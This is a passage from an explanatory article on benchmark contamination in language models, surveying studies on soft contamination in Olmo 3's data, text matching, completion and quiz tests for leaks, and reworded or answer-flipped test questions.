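Some training examples set the same task as a test question in different words, which places them between leaked text and text that is only on the same topic. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such examples in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

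They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on three kinds of text related to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form:

| Training text | Accuracy on MuSR |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 66.0% |
| Exact copies of half the puzzles | 87–88% |
| Rewritten versions of the same half | 86–88% |
| Similar texts that do not set the same task | 65–69% |

Similar text hardly helped, so the distinction that word overlap and density miss can greatly change a score. However, accuracy rose just as much on the half of the puzzles the researchers had held back. The model had apparently learned to solve this type of puzzle, partly from worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, rather than memorised particular answers.

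Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. By that standard, a worked example of Ohm's law with different numbers contaminates the 12-volt question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any closely related information that points towards the correct answer. Almost every page that explains Ohm's law would then count as contamination, and a benchmark that tests a frequent concept would be contaminated by definition. No test of knowledge could be clean under that definition, so it is more useful to reserve "contamination" for leaked questions and answers.

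### Matching text in an open corpus

Finding a long passage from a test question in the training data is the most direct evidence of a leak. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) warns that matching short word sequences can give many false alarms. For example, the phrase "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training text, according to Anand, but most of the pages containing it need not include a benchmark problem.

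Anand therefore searched for longer extracts from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Of the 219 problems that were long enough, 77 (35%) had a 25-word extract that appeared in OLMo 2's training text. A match that long is very unlikely to occur by chance.

Matching's main weakness is that it misses rewordings and translations, but a developer's filters can miss exact copies too. *Olmo 3* describes a tool that samples word sequences from documents at regular intervals, compares them with benchmark text and then checks the area around any match. The developers applied it to data for the middle stage of training, but Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for a later stage. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

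A match also doesn't show that the leak changed the model's answers. Singh makes this point and argues for measuring how much exposure raises a score.

### Completing withheld wording

If researchers can't search the training text, they can show a model the beginning of a test question and check whether it reproduces the rest. Anand tested this method on MATH-500 and on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which predates both contests, every exact completion of an AIME problem is a false alarm:

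| Share of the problem shown | MATH-500 problems completed exactly | AIME problems completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 60% | 8.8% | 0% |
| 80% | 25.4% | 13.3% |

AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the first 80% of the problem. A rule that accepts close matches caused false alarms with less of the problem shown. At 60%, it flagged 2.1% of the AIME problems across all seven models.

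Comparing models from different developers helps remove predictable endings. Anand kept only the close matches that models from other families mostly failed to produce. This left 11.4% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and at most 1.6% for models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, which is good evidence that some of the problems were in Qwen2.5's training data.

The test may miss a leak if the model has since been trained further. An earlier study gave models 60% of each MATH-500 problem and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, while a DeepSeek model built on it completed only 2.6%. The DeepSeek model may still benefit from the leak without being able to recite the text, although Anand notes that this is not proven.

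Golchin and Surdeanu (2025) test for contamination with a quiz in which a model has to pick the original question from copies with a few words changed. The original may read more naturally than the copies, so a model could pick it without having seen it before, which would be a false positive.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter test. The researchers gave base models, which have not yet been trained for chat, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other questions from the same benchmark, in order and with their answers. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble" in one programming problem, which knowledge of the subject can't explain.

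By this test, 6.9% of MMLU had leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and at most 0.5% into the three other models. The audit tested different models, but its figure of 72.5% is so much higher that its looser criteria probably explain much of the gap. The strict test has false positives too. All four models produced 13–14% of WinoGrande, whose sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can construct one from the other. The test also misses any leaked question that a model doesn't recite in full.

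The researchers recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. This method overcorrects, since the model could probably have solved some of those questions without the leak.

### Reworded and newly written questions

A fall in accuracy on new questions suggests that a leak raised the original score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. As with altered laws, added difficulty could also explain the falls.

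Singh's experiment shows how badly a test with reworded questions can miss a leak. Each of 2,048 tasks had four options, and only a private key identified the right one, so a model without the key could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the keys to a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 on reworded ones. Comparing accuracy on the two sets would have shown a drop of less than half a point, despite the leak. The reworded tasks relied on the same keys, so the leaked information was probably easier to use than in an ordinary exam question.

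Changing the answer as well as the wording is more likely to expose a leak. Wei and colleagues planted WinoGrande questions in training text and tested models on the paired versions, in which a small change reverses the correct answer. What the models learned from the planted questions did not carry over to their pairs. For the 12-volt question, a tester could raise the voltage to 20, which changes the answer from 3 amperes to 5. A model that still answers 3 has probably recited the original.
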